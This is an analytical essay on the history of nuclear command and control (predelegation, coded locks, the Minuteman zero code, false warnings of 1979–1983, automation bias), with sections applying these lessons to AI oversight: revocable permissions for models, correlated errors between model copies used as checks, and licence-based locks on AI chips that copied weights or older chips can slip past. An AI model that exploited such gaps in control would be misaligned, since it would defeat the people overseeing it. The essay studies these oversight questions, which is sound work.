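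Johnson's advisers met on 14 October 1968 to change the instructions. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting*, Clark Clifford, the new secretary of defense, recommended that commanders be able to respond against either the Soviet Union or China, and on a limited scale if the attack was small or accidental. They would also answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The last change, an administrative one, split the instructions into two documents. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, called the revision essential and the old arrangement "dangerous." The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day. The new instructions for the main commanders also covered the transfer of their "personal authority" if they were unavailable.

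The later history of the advance permission is much less clear. Feaver and Geers cite a report that the government planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of it. Research by Bruce Blair, which the National Security Archive summarised in 1998, indicates that predelegation lasted until at least the late 1980s. Both could be true if the revocation was partial or never took place. When the first documents came out, the White House declined to comment, but unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of predelegation still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). In 2017 Feaver and Geers wrote that the public did not know whether any such permission remained.

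### The case for and against

The main argument for predelegation is that it protects against decapitation. Feaver and Geers compare it with the alternatives. Presidential succession passes through a long list of civilians, many of whom might die in the same attack and few of whom would be ready to manage a nuclear war. Passing command down the military hierarchy would be faster, but its legal basis is doubtful, and if communications were intermittent, several people could each think they were in charge.

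Advance permission avoids some of this because the president's instructions stand in for the order he would have given. The commander acts lawfully, and the president can make the terms as narrow as he likes and take back control if communications return. Advance permission is also cheap, while a communications network that could survive every attack would be enormously expensive, if engineers could build one at all.

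Feaver and Geers argue, however, that the arrangement depends on the commander's integrity, since a commander with advance permission already has everything he needs to give a valid order. Officers may also judge differently from civilians. A commander about to lose his weapons feels pressure to use them, while a president might accept the loss to keep a war from spreading.

Writing the rule is also difficult, because it must be general enough to fit the crisis that occurs but specific enough that the commander isn't making policy. Returning control to the president is harder than the lapse clause implies, since the commander may have already acted by the time a president regains contact in the middle of a nuclear exchange.

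Feaver and Geers find a stronger case for advance permission with defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped missiles for shooting down bombers. These have only a short time to work, and they would explode mainly over the United States and Canada, so a mistake would put less pressure on the Soviet Union to retaliate. But the declassified documents show the permission grew well beyond defence.

### From nuclear weapons to cyber defence

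Feaver and Geers then ask whether military cyber commanders should have similar permission. Cyber war shares the speed, surprise and specialised technology of nuclear war, and its speed is extreme, since malicious code can do its damage before an officer has evaluated any evidence. They therefore suggest that the real equivalent of nuclear predelegation may be an automated response, at least for network defence.

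Two differences between nuclear and cyber attacks count against copying the nuclear arrangement. Leaders could usually tell where a ballistic missile came from, but a hacker can hide the origin of an attack by routing it through computers in several countries. In 2008 the American military found malicious code on its networks, including classified ones, and could not establish exactly who was responsible. It banned flash drives across the forces, a defence that did not require knowing who the culprit was. The other difference is the scale of the harm. In 2017 Feaver and Geers judged that cyber attacks did not threaten the country's survival, so leaders had less reason to accept the risks of delegation.

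Feaver and Geers conclude that any advance permission should mainly cover defence. Network administrators can block hostile traffic without knowing who sent it, and they already have the authority to do so. A commander who strikes back might stop a single malicious process on the attacking computer or, in an extreme case, shut the machine down, but that machine might also serve a hospital. They expect cyber permission to spread from defence to offence even more easily than nuclear permission did, because cyber weapons are less destructive.

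### Advance permission for a trained model

Feaver and Geers stop at automated cyber defence, but their argument can be extended to trained AI models. An officer with sealed instructions and a model with trained behaviour both act on conditions that other people set beforehand. But the officer can ask what the president meant. Eisenhower knew his text would not cover every case, so he sent Gates to explain it to the commanders. A model can give a sensible explanation of a phrase such as "major assault" and still act inconsistently with that explanation in a situation unlike those in its training.

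The comparison doesn't always favour the officer. LeMay's remark and the conversation at Kunsan suggest that officers could stretch a rule or misunderstand its scope. Developers can test a model in thousands of simulated incidents before giving it any permission, which wasn't possible with an officer, but such tests help only if the model behaves the same way in a real event. Seven copies of one model with the same data would also probably make the same mistake about an ambiguous warning, whereas seven commanders could have judged it differently.

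Permission could be easier to revoke from an AI system than from a military commander. Eisenhower's permission lapsed when contact returned, but the commander had to recognise this and stop. Engineers can make an AI system's access expire unless a person renews it. Automatic expiry would have defeated the purpose of nuclear predelegation, which existed for the hours when nobody could renew anything. Most uses of AI don't require authority to continue in those conditions. A network-defence program that loses contact with its supervisors can stop striking back and still block traffic. Anyone who cites the nuclear precedent for letting it continue to strike needs to show that stopping would be worse.

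Changing an AI model's instructions may be harder than changing commanders' instructions was in 1968, when officials could brief each commander on the new text. A new written rule does not by itself change what a model learned in training, and developers have to replace or retrain every copy that still follows the old rule.

An officer who accepted advance permission knew he could face a court martial for exceeding it. A model cannot be held accountable in that way, so responsibility has to rest with the people who trained it, deployed it and set its conditions. When several organisations are involved, each can plausibly blame another. Eisenhower's demand to approve every authorising commander personally suggests one remedy, which is to require a named official to approve each permission and answer for what follows.

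Secrecy made the nuclear rules harder to correct. According to Burr, even the people writing top-secret studies of weaknesses in the command system could not discuss predelegation. The rules still required attacking China along with the Soviet Union until 1968, although the main war plan had already dropped that requirement. Feaver and Geers accept that publishing too much would help an enemy defeat the system, but they favour clear public rules for cyber defenders. Publishing Eisenhower's full instructions in 1959 would have shown readers what he had permitted. Publishing a trained model's written instructions would reveal less, because readers would still have to test the model to find out what it will do.

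## Coded locks on nuclear weapons

As civilians gave up custody of nuclear weapons, they turned to coded locks called permissive action links, or PALs, which prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. The need for them was most obvious where American bombs hung under other countries' aircraft.

### The inspection of 1960

In November and December 1960, members of the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear weapons toured NATO bases in Europe. American law required the United States to keep possession of the weapons that allied forces would use in a war. The visitors found allied planes on the runways, loaded with American bombs and ready to take off, with allied pilots in the cockpits. At one German airfield, the only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist advising the committee, was the man who told the sentry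 to shoot at the bomb.

At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled that the Americans had "just a token custody". One base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. Holifield worried about spies, sabotage and what he called a colonel's revolt in countries with unstable governments. He also thought most of Congress wrongly believed the military was obeying the law on possession. During the trip, Agnew had suggested an electronic lock whose master control Americans would keep, and the weapons laboratories soon began work on one.

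The committee sent its report to the White House in February 1961. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and Bundy then stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until there were plans for locks.

### Kennedy's order

Kennedy made the commitment on 6 June 1962 in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), usually called NSAM 160. It covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those that American forces would use. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options. The smallest would cost $2.9 million and covered allied aircraft on alert and missiles in Turkey and Italy. Kennedy chose the largest, which would cost about $23 million and also covered weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. Wiesner expected crews to finish the work by August 1964.

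Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

- stop one mentally disturbed person from using a weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle
- make a weapon useless to a group or government that seized it

Wiesner thought existing safeguards already went some way towards the first aim. The last would need weapons that destroyed themselves if someone tried to get around the lock, and engineers had not yet developed these. He based the programme on what the available equipment could do quickly, rather than on any one of these aims. He concluded that the equipment would probably stop a disturbed individual and would deter troops from acting without orders.

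Most bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs and short-range weapons would get a simpler combination lock for the time being. The Davy Crockett, a very small missile that might be used close to the front, would get no lock because one was too hard to fit.

Any level of command could hold the codes to the locks. Wiesner told Kennedy that, if circumstances demanded it, officials could give the codes to the American custodian in the field and return to the readiness of 1962. This addressed the worry that a lock would disable the weapons in a war. It also meant that the president could have tight control or almost none, depending on who held the codes.

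### Resistance and delay

The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Officials first called the coded lock a "prescribed action link", then renamed it a "permissive action link" because that sounded less restrictive and they hoped to win the military's support.

At the 1962 hearing General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, accepted locks on weapons that foreigners might get hold of but opposed hurrying them onto weapons that only Americans handled. He argued that communications would be unreliable in a nuclear war, and that the loss of one headquarters could leave American troops with weapons that didn't work. "We can be disarmed in effect", he said. Holifield agreed. The committee had wanted protection against saboteurs and seizure, and he thought the White House had gone too far by including weapons on American ships.

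The Pentagon did see one large advantage in locks, which let commanders keep weapons near the front with less risk of unauthorized use. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004), a note by a computer scientist who studies the history of PALs, explains that NATO wanted small nuclear weapons near the West German border, where Soviet-led forces might overrun them. A junior officer about to lose his position might also fire one in desperation.

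In March 1963 the government gave the programme the highest national priority (US National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). Installation still continued long past Wiesner's date. In 1974, when fighting broke out between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the secretary of defense learned that many of the smaller American weapons had no PAL. Crews took two more years to finish fitting the PALs. In 1981 about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. Navy weapons at sea had no PALs, since no foreign troops were near them and a submarine could not count on receiving a code.

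### The eight zeros

A PAL is part of the weapon, but long-range missiles also have controls on the launch equipment. The best-known story about nuclear codes concerns these launch controls. According to War on the Rocks, technicians unlock the PAL on silo and submarine missiles before they mount the warhead. After that, only the launch controls and the crew can prevent an unauthorised launch.

Bruce Blair, who served in a launch crew for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, claims in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that Strategic Air Command had set the code to eight zeros so that the code could not delay a launch. He writes that the crews' checklist included making sure that nobody had dialled in anything else. McNamara told Blair that, as secretary of defense, he had personally seen to the installation of the locks. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara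 said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

Ten years later a congressional committee asked the military about this. The military replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied by citing Air Force documents. A technical manual in force in 1973 stated that the code switches would normally be set to 00000000. The launch checklist included a step for a crew member to turn the enabling switch, but none for entering a code. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch control centres, which would end their "independent launch capability". After the change, crews needed a code that came with the launch order.

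The denial may be true in a narrow sense. According to the manual, turning the switch released a "secure code" to the missile controls, and that code may not have been the zeros on the dials. But the lock would still have been ineffective, because the crew could release the code without receiving anything from outside. The 1977 history supports Blair on what matters for control, which is that a launch crew already had what it needed to unlock its missiles before the change.

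Bellovin argues that Blair was wrong to call the Minuteman control a PAL, and that the designers of PALs were worried about capture of the weapons, not about American launch officers. He is right that the control was not a PAL. But McNamara believed that the Minuteman locks prevented unauthorised launches, so he was mistaken about his own forces whatever the locks are called.

Strategic Air Command made the repair because it wanted to save money by using fewer crews. Each crew would have more frequent shifts, so the command decided to let one officer sleep on duty, and it needed a lock to compensate for having one fewer officer awake. By Blair's account, crews had been napping against the rules all along.

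### Why British submarines have no such lock

Britain decided against external codes. In 1966 the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, called for "ironclad" control of nuclear weapons. The Royal Navy replied that it would be invidious to suggest its officers might "act in defiance of their clear orders", according to *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, a 2007 report by the BBC programme *Newsnight*. The Royal Air Force, which kept its nuclear bombs until 1998, didn't fit permissive action links either.

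There is a better argument for going without PALs than the Navy's, which sounds like wounded pride. *UNITED KINGDOM* (Gower, 2019), by a former submarine commander who later oversaw nuclear policy at the defence ministry, attributes their absence to the "last resort" letters. Each new prime minister writes to the submarine commanders with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the British government. A submarine that needed a code from London could not carry out those instructions, so each one sails with everything required for a launch.

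Britain relies on its submarine crews as the safeguard. Two authenticated operators handle the prime minister's order at every stage, and on board, two officers other than the captain check it. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) described the defence ministry's response to a BBC report that a submarine could in theory fire without a code from the prime minister. The ministry said PAL-type safeguards were "not relevant" because a launch requires key members of a 150-person crew.

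A missile submarine hidden in the ocean is much harder to capture than a bomb on a German runway. The remaining risk is that the crew members needed for a launch act together, either in a conspiracy or because they mistakenly believe London has been destroyed. Britain accepts this risk so that an enemy can't disarm it by killing the prime minister.

### Two operators and two copies

British crews depend on an extreme form of the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part in handling or launching a nuclear weapon. In an American missile control centre, each officer can open only one of the two locks on the safe that holds the authentication codes, and one person can't reach both launch keys at once.

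Requiring two operators to agree makes wrongful action less likely but failure to act more likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that each operator acts when he shouldn't 1% of the time and refuses a proper order 5% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Both will act wrongly in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or 0.01%, which is a hundred times less often than one operator alone. But either operator can now block a proper order. Both will comply in 0.95 × 0.95 of cases, or 90.25%, so the pair will fail to act 9.75% of the time, almost twice as often as one operator alone.

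Military planners can recover much of the lost reliability by adding more pairs, as they do with land-based missiles, where any two of five crews can launch. With the same invented figures and fully independent errors, a proper order would fail about 0.04% of the time, and a wrongful launch would occur in about one in ten million cases.

A two-operator check works best when the operators' errors are independent. Two copies of one AI model with the same data would mostly make the same mistakes. For two operators with the same error rate *p*, the chance that both err is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *r* is the correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide).

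| Invented example | Wrongful action | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 1% | 5% |
| Two, independent | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Two, correlation 0.1 | 0.11% | 9.3% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 0.5% | 7.4% |
| Two identical copies | 1% | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes wrongful action eleven times as common as with independent operators. Extra identical copies add no protection. In practice, two copies may differ a little because many models choose their outputs partly at random. This randomness helps with borderline cases but not with an error both copies learned in training.

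Human operators aren't fully independent either. Two officers in one bunker have had the same training and read the same message, and an officer who is asleep can't act as a check. Strategic Command tests its crews only for failure to act. The Nautilus Institute points out that the command doesn't combine the results with the reliability of the weapons, so even the overall chance of success is unknown.

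A useful second check on an AI system would have to fail for different reasons than the system itself, as satellites and radars do in missile warning. It might be a model built separately and trained on different data, or a person with another source of information. A person who sees only the first model's conclusion is a weak check, because automation bias makes that person more likely to agree with it.

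### Locks for AI chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the clearest use of PALs as a precedent for AI in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They discuss dividing the "start switch" for very large training runs among several parties, who would vote on a run or veto it. They cite PALs as evidence that governments have accepted similar mechanisms for other dangerous technologies. They also call the idea speculative, suitable perhaps only for extreme situations, and warn that it could give enormous power to anyone with a veto.

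Their description of PALs as requiring several authorised people confuses the lock with the two-person rule. Under Wiesner's plan, a single officer could hold the number. A PAL separates the person who has the weapon from the person who can unlock it, which makes it a better precedent for chips that other people hold. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each AI chip, each of which would stop essential operations unless it received a current, authentic licence. A stolen or smuggled chip would become useless when its licence ran out. An American-made chip in a foreign data centre would then be much like an American bomb on an allied plane, except that the foreign company would usually own the chip.

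Other designs are meant to check what a chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the researcher David Dalrymple's idea of putting the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which could verify how people use the chip and enforce rules, such as a limit on the computing used to train a model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers more modest tools that would confirm a chip's location or limit how many chips can be linked together.

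Some of the parts already exist. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites iPhones that refuse unauthorised apps and Google's remote checks on the chips in its data centres (CNAS, 2024). The complete systems are much less mature. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the guarantee processors as conceptual and recommends working on simpler licences in parallel. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) still treated them as a proposal, mainly for new chips, and expected older chips to run for years with few or no guarantees.

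According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two advanced AI models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them less than three weeks later. The government could use a legal order instead of a lock because Anthropic could change who had access to the models.

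### Locking something that can be copied

That method fails once a model leaves the company's computers. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* objects that people can copy, alter and distribute a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, beyond anyone's control. Copying weakens a lock as much as it weakens custody, because once one person removes a software lock, they can share the unlocked version with everyone.

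The reply is to lock the chips instead of the model, since a copied model still needs hardware, and advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that chip-producing countries require security features that make models harder to steal and controls that could remotely disable diverted chips.

This is a good answer for training the largest models, which takes large numbers of new chips in one place. It is weaker for running a leaked model, which takes far fewer chips, so older, unlocked ones may be enough. An inspector would also find it hard to detect the misuse afterwards. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, while a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace in a data centre.

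The Minuteman case raises a different problem, which would remain even if the chips worked perfectly. Strategic Air Command was more afraid that a missile would fail to launch than that one would launch without permission, and it ran the lock accordingly. A company whose data centre would stop when a licence expired would have a similar reason to want automatic renewal. A regulator would need to check whether the chip has a lock and how operators use it.

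## False warnings of attack, 1979 to 1983

A leader who believes a false alarm can still order a nuclear launch, because locks on the weapons only block launches that nobody authorised. Three false alarms, in November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983, are now standard evidence in arguments for keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions.

### Thousands of routine warnings

In 1980 four American command posts shared the work of missile warning: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon's war room, and a backup war room in Maryland. When a sensor picked up something unusual, their duty officers held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs joined a "threat assessment conference". The last stage, a "missile attack conference" that would have included the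 president, had never been called.

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the system that year. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, an average of almost seven a day. Another 147 conferences dealt with possible threats to North America. Not all the routine conferences were false alarms in the usual sense, because officers also held them when they moved or reconfigured a sensor.

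Only four cases in those 18 months reached a threat assessment conference. In October 1979 a radar registered a falling rocket body as a missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. The other two alarms came from NORAD's own computers. Before June 1980 nobody kept records of false data from computers and communications equipment, but NORAD guessed that such errors occurred two or three times a year. A rare kind of error therefore caused half of the most serious alarms. Four cases are too few to prove much, but officers dealt with odd sensor readings every day and had very little practice with a computer reporting missiles that no sensor had detected.

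### The test scenario of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. The missiles displayed included more than 200 launched from submarines, and the National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the incident to President Carter in a top-secret memorandum, which the White House aide William Odom forwarded with a covering note, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). A simulated attack meant for testing had entered the live warning system, which automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

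The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Officers there and at SAC could check the display because the satellites and some radars sent them data directly as well as through NORAD. Within a minute they saw that the direct data didn't match the display. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had picked up none of the 200 submarine missiles. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers also contacted the radar sites. Brown wrote that they had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from when the test data appeared until NORAD formally stated its confidence that there was no attack.

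By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the airborne command post that would carry the president in a nuclear war, though he was not on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews also went on the highest alert and that bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown had a motive to be reassuring, but his account dates from the same month, and many airmen could easily have contradicted a false statement.

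The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says the attack scenario was software that moved "inexplicably" from a test into the live display. It calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape a distortion. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that four months of tests had not reproduced the exact fault. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

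Officials had to prevent another false warning without knowing exactly what had gone wrong. They banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without first telling the other users. They also built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a specialist on the Soviet Union at the State Department, wrote that such alerts weren't rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

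### The faulty chip of June 1980

Seven months later, a communications device generated false missile warnings. The first came on 28 May 1980, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the backup war room's display showed 9,000 for about as long. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody held a conference.

The longer alarm came on 3 June. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) reconstructed the timeline from records that don't fully agree. The times below are early morning, Washington time.

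| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds |
| 2:27 | SAC sends crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC's display has cleared; crews stop the engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
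| 2:39 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD issues a formal "no" |
| 2:57 | The Pentagon ends the conference; SAC ends its alert a minute later |

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screen received its information by another route and showed no attack, so its officers could correctly say there was none. But they had no display of the outgoing messages, so they could not see that their equipment was reporting an attack to the other command posts.

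The chip explains most but not all of the evidence. Podvig points out that random 2s don't produce a count of 9,000 missiles, or the count of 6 that the Pentagon saw in the next incident. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

Officers told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts were seeing different things. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles that had all supposedly landed already.

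The alert lasted 33 minutes. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no danger. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, since NORAD had assessed the information as false nine minutes before the conference. The higher-level conference also triggered further steps, including the Pacific aircraft's take-off. He thinks the officers kept following their checklists because the checklists had no option for distrusting the display.

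On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings returned. Software added after the first alarm failed to catch them. SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines, and didn't end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display, well after the Pentagon had ended its conference. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that SAC took such steps even on ambiguous data because its bombers had so little time to escape. Starting an engine is easy to reverse, but Podvig finds it hard to justify sounding the alarm again when everyone knew the system was producing errors.

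This time the repairs dealt with both the equipment and the rules:

- NORAD gave its line-check messages a different format, added software to check outgoing warnings, and installed a display of what it was sending.
- The command posts kept voice lines open so that they could quickly compare what they saw.
- SAC could no longer raise its alert because of one display. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper, required it to wait for medium or high confidence from NORAD, or for data directly from the sensors.

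Brown wrote to Carter that the incidents weakened his confidence in the computers, and that he wanted to make sure repeated false alarms did not cause officers to ignore a real one. But in talking points for outside questions, he recommended saying there was "no chance" that ambiguous computer information would lead to an irretrievable action (Brown, 1980, *False Missile Alerts*). Five years later, GAO told Congress that NORAD had addressed the known problems but that false events had not stopped.

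In the best-known story from these years, told by Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, and Gates blamed exercise tapes, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems likelier because that alarm began just before 2:30 a.m. in Washington, the missile count jumped past 2,000, and Odom later wrote that he had listened to the conference call that night.

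### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a period of high tension, with the United States about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe. The satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more, one after another (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). After about five minutes, Petrov decided the reports were false and told his superiors so, according to David Hoffman, who interviewed him for the Washington Post in 1999.

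Petrov had no proof that the alarm was false, but he reasoned that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Physics Today adds that he distrusted the satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar was weak evidence at first, though, because it couldn't have detected real missiles until some minutes later.

He also knew the system unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department that wrote its algorithms and spent most of his time improving the software. The satellites had entered service in late 1982, before they were fully ready. The usual explanation for the alarm is that sunlight reflected off high clouds and the system registered it as rocket exhaust. Soviet engineers reportedly guarded against a repeat by comparing the readings with those of a satellite that viewed the missile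 fields from another angle. Far less is publicly known about these repairs than about the American ones.

Nobody has given a good reason to doubt Petrov's account of that night, but the claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is a legend. The computer had already sent the alarm to his superiors automatically, so he could advise them but couldn't suppress it. There were at least three levels of command above his post, and any of them could have recognised the error: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff.

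Even if everyone involved had believed the alarm, Soviet procedure probably would not have led to a launch. The Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate. After a warning, the leadership could issue a preliminary command that readied the forces, but a launch required nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Specialists have reconstructed this procedure without the orders in force that night. The Soviet Union was also working towards the ability to launch while an attack was still arriving, so this safeguard was weakening.

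Petrov couldn't know how his superiors would react, and his decision took courage. But he doubted the system partly because he had helped to build it, so his decision is a poor precedent for expecting any officer placed beside a machine to catch its mistakes.

### Must such systems fail?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't foresee. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so fast that people have little chance to intervene. In his view, better management can't remove the danger, and extra safety devices may add to it by giving the parts new ways to interact. NORAD's line check fits this argument well. Engineers added it to make sure that the circuits worked, but a bad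 chip caused it to send false warnings of an attack.

A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, among them aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed this record to leaders who put safety first, backup equipment and staff, constant training, and a habit of learning from small errors. Their work became known as high-reliability theory. Hart and Goldwater took a similar view of the June 1980 false warnings, writing that the electronics produced wrong information but "the human part correctly evaluated it".

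The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against American nuclear records in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No accidental nuclear war had occurred, which seemed to support the Berkeley group, so he looked for near misses and examined how the military had responded to them. He found many, including some that a safety measure had helped cause. In one near miss, during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida because a test tape was running when a satellite came into view. In 1979, test data again appeared as a real attack.

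Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. He also gave a political explanation for the repeated errors, arguing that military organisations protected their reputations by blaming a cheap chip or a careless operator instead of the design. La Porte replied that Sagan had attacked a straw man, since the Berkeley group had described how some organisations did unusually well and had never promised freedom from accidents.

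Documents released since Sagan wrote strengthen his argument that the military learned little from false alarms. NORAD had a warning on 28 May 1980, six days before the long alarm, and a software fix failed three days after that alarm. The military did learn something, since it launched fighters in November 1979 and none in June 1980. GAO considered the 1979 and 1980 failures preventable, which counts against Perrow's stronger claim that nothing would have helped.

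Perrow's claim that an accident must come eventually is hard to test, because no number of years without one can refute it. Those years don't prove safety either. At a hypothetical 1% annual chance of accidental nuclear war, a country would still have a 64% chance of getting through 45 years without one.

### How much an alarm proves

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. In an invented example, suppose the chance of an attack in a given period is one in a million, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 periods without an attack.

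In 100 million such periods there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of about 10,100 alarms would be real, so a single alarm means roughly a 1% chance of attack. The table shows the effects of different improvements.

| Invented case | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
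| Perfect detection | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two independent systems must agree | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two systems whose false alarms have a correlation of 0.01 | 98 | 101 | 49% |

Even a tenfold cut in false alarms, which would be a large engineering success, would leave about ten of every eleven alarms false. Checking alarms against a second system with the same error rates helps much more, but even a slight correlation between the two systems' errors removes much of the benefit, as it does with two launch officers. In 1979 and 1980, the direct satellite and radar feeds served as the second system.

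The result also depends on the chance of attack before the alarm sounds. If a crisis raised that chance from one in a million to one in a thousand, an alarm from the original system would mean about a 91% chance of attack. Nobody can measure the starting figure. An officer who overestimates it, as people may in a tense month such as September 1983, will believe a signal he would dismiss in a quiet month. Sagan made the related point that the American alarms might have ended worse if they had coincided with a political crisis or Soviet missile tests.

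### Would an officer doubt an AI?

Experiments on automation bias show that professionals can follow an automated system even when their instruments contradict it. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator where an automated message falsely reported an engine fire while the other indicators stayed normal. Every pilot who received the message shut down the engine. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared.

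Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest study in a security setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants could change their first answer after seeing a suggestion that the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The task's difficulty and participants' self-confidence also affected whether they switched.

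The participants were members of the public and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. In a smaller experiment, Friso Selten and colleagues (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from an AI system. The officers followed the advice more readily when it matched their own judgement, and an explanation of how the system had reached it made no difference. In a missile alarm, the same tendency could lead an officer who expects no attack to question a false warning, and one who already fears an attack to believe it.

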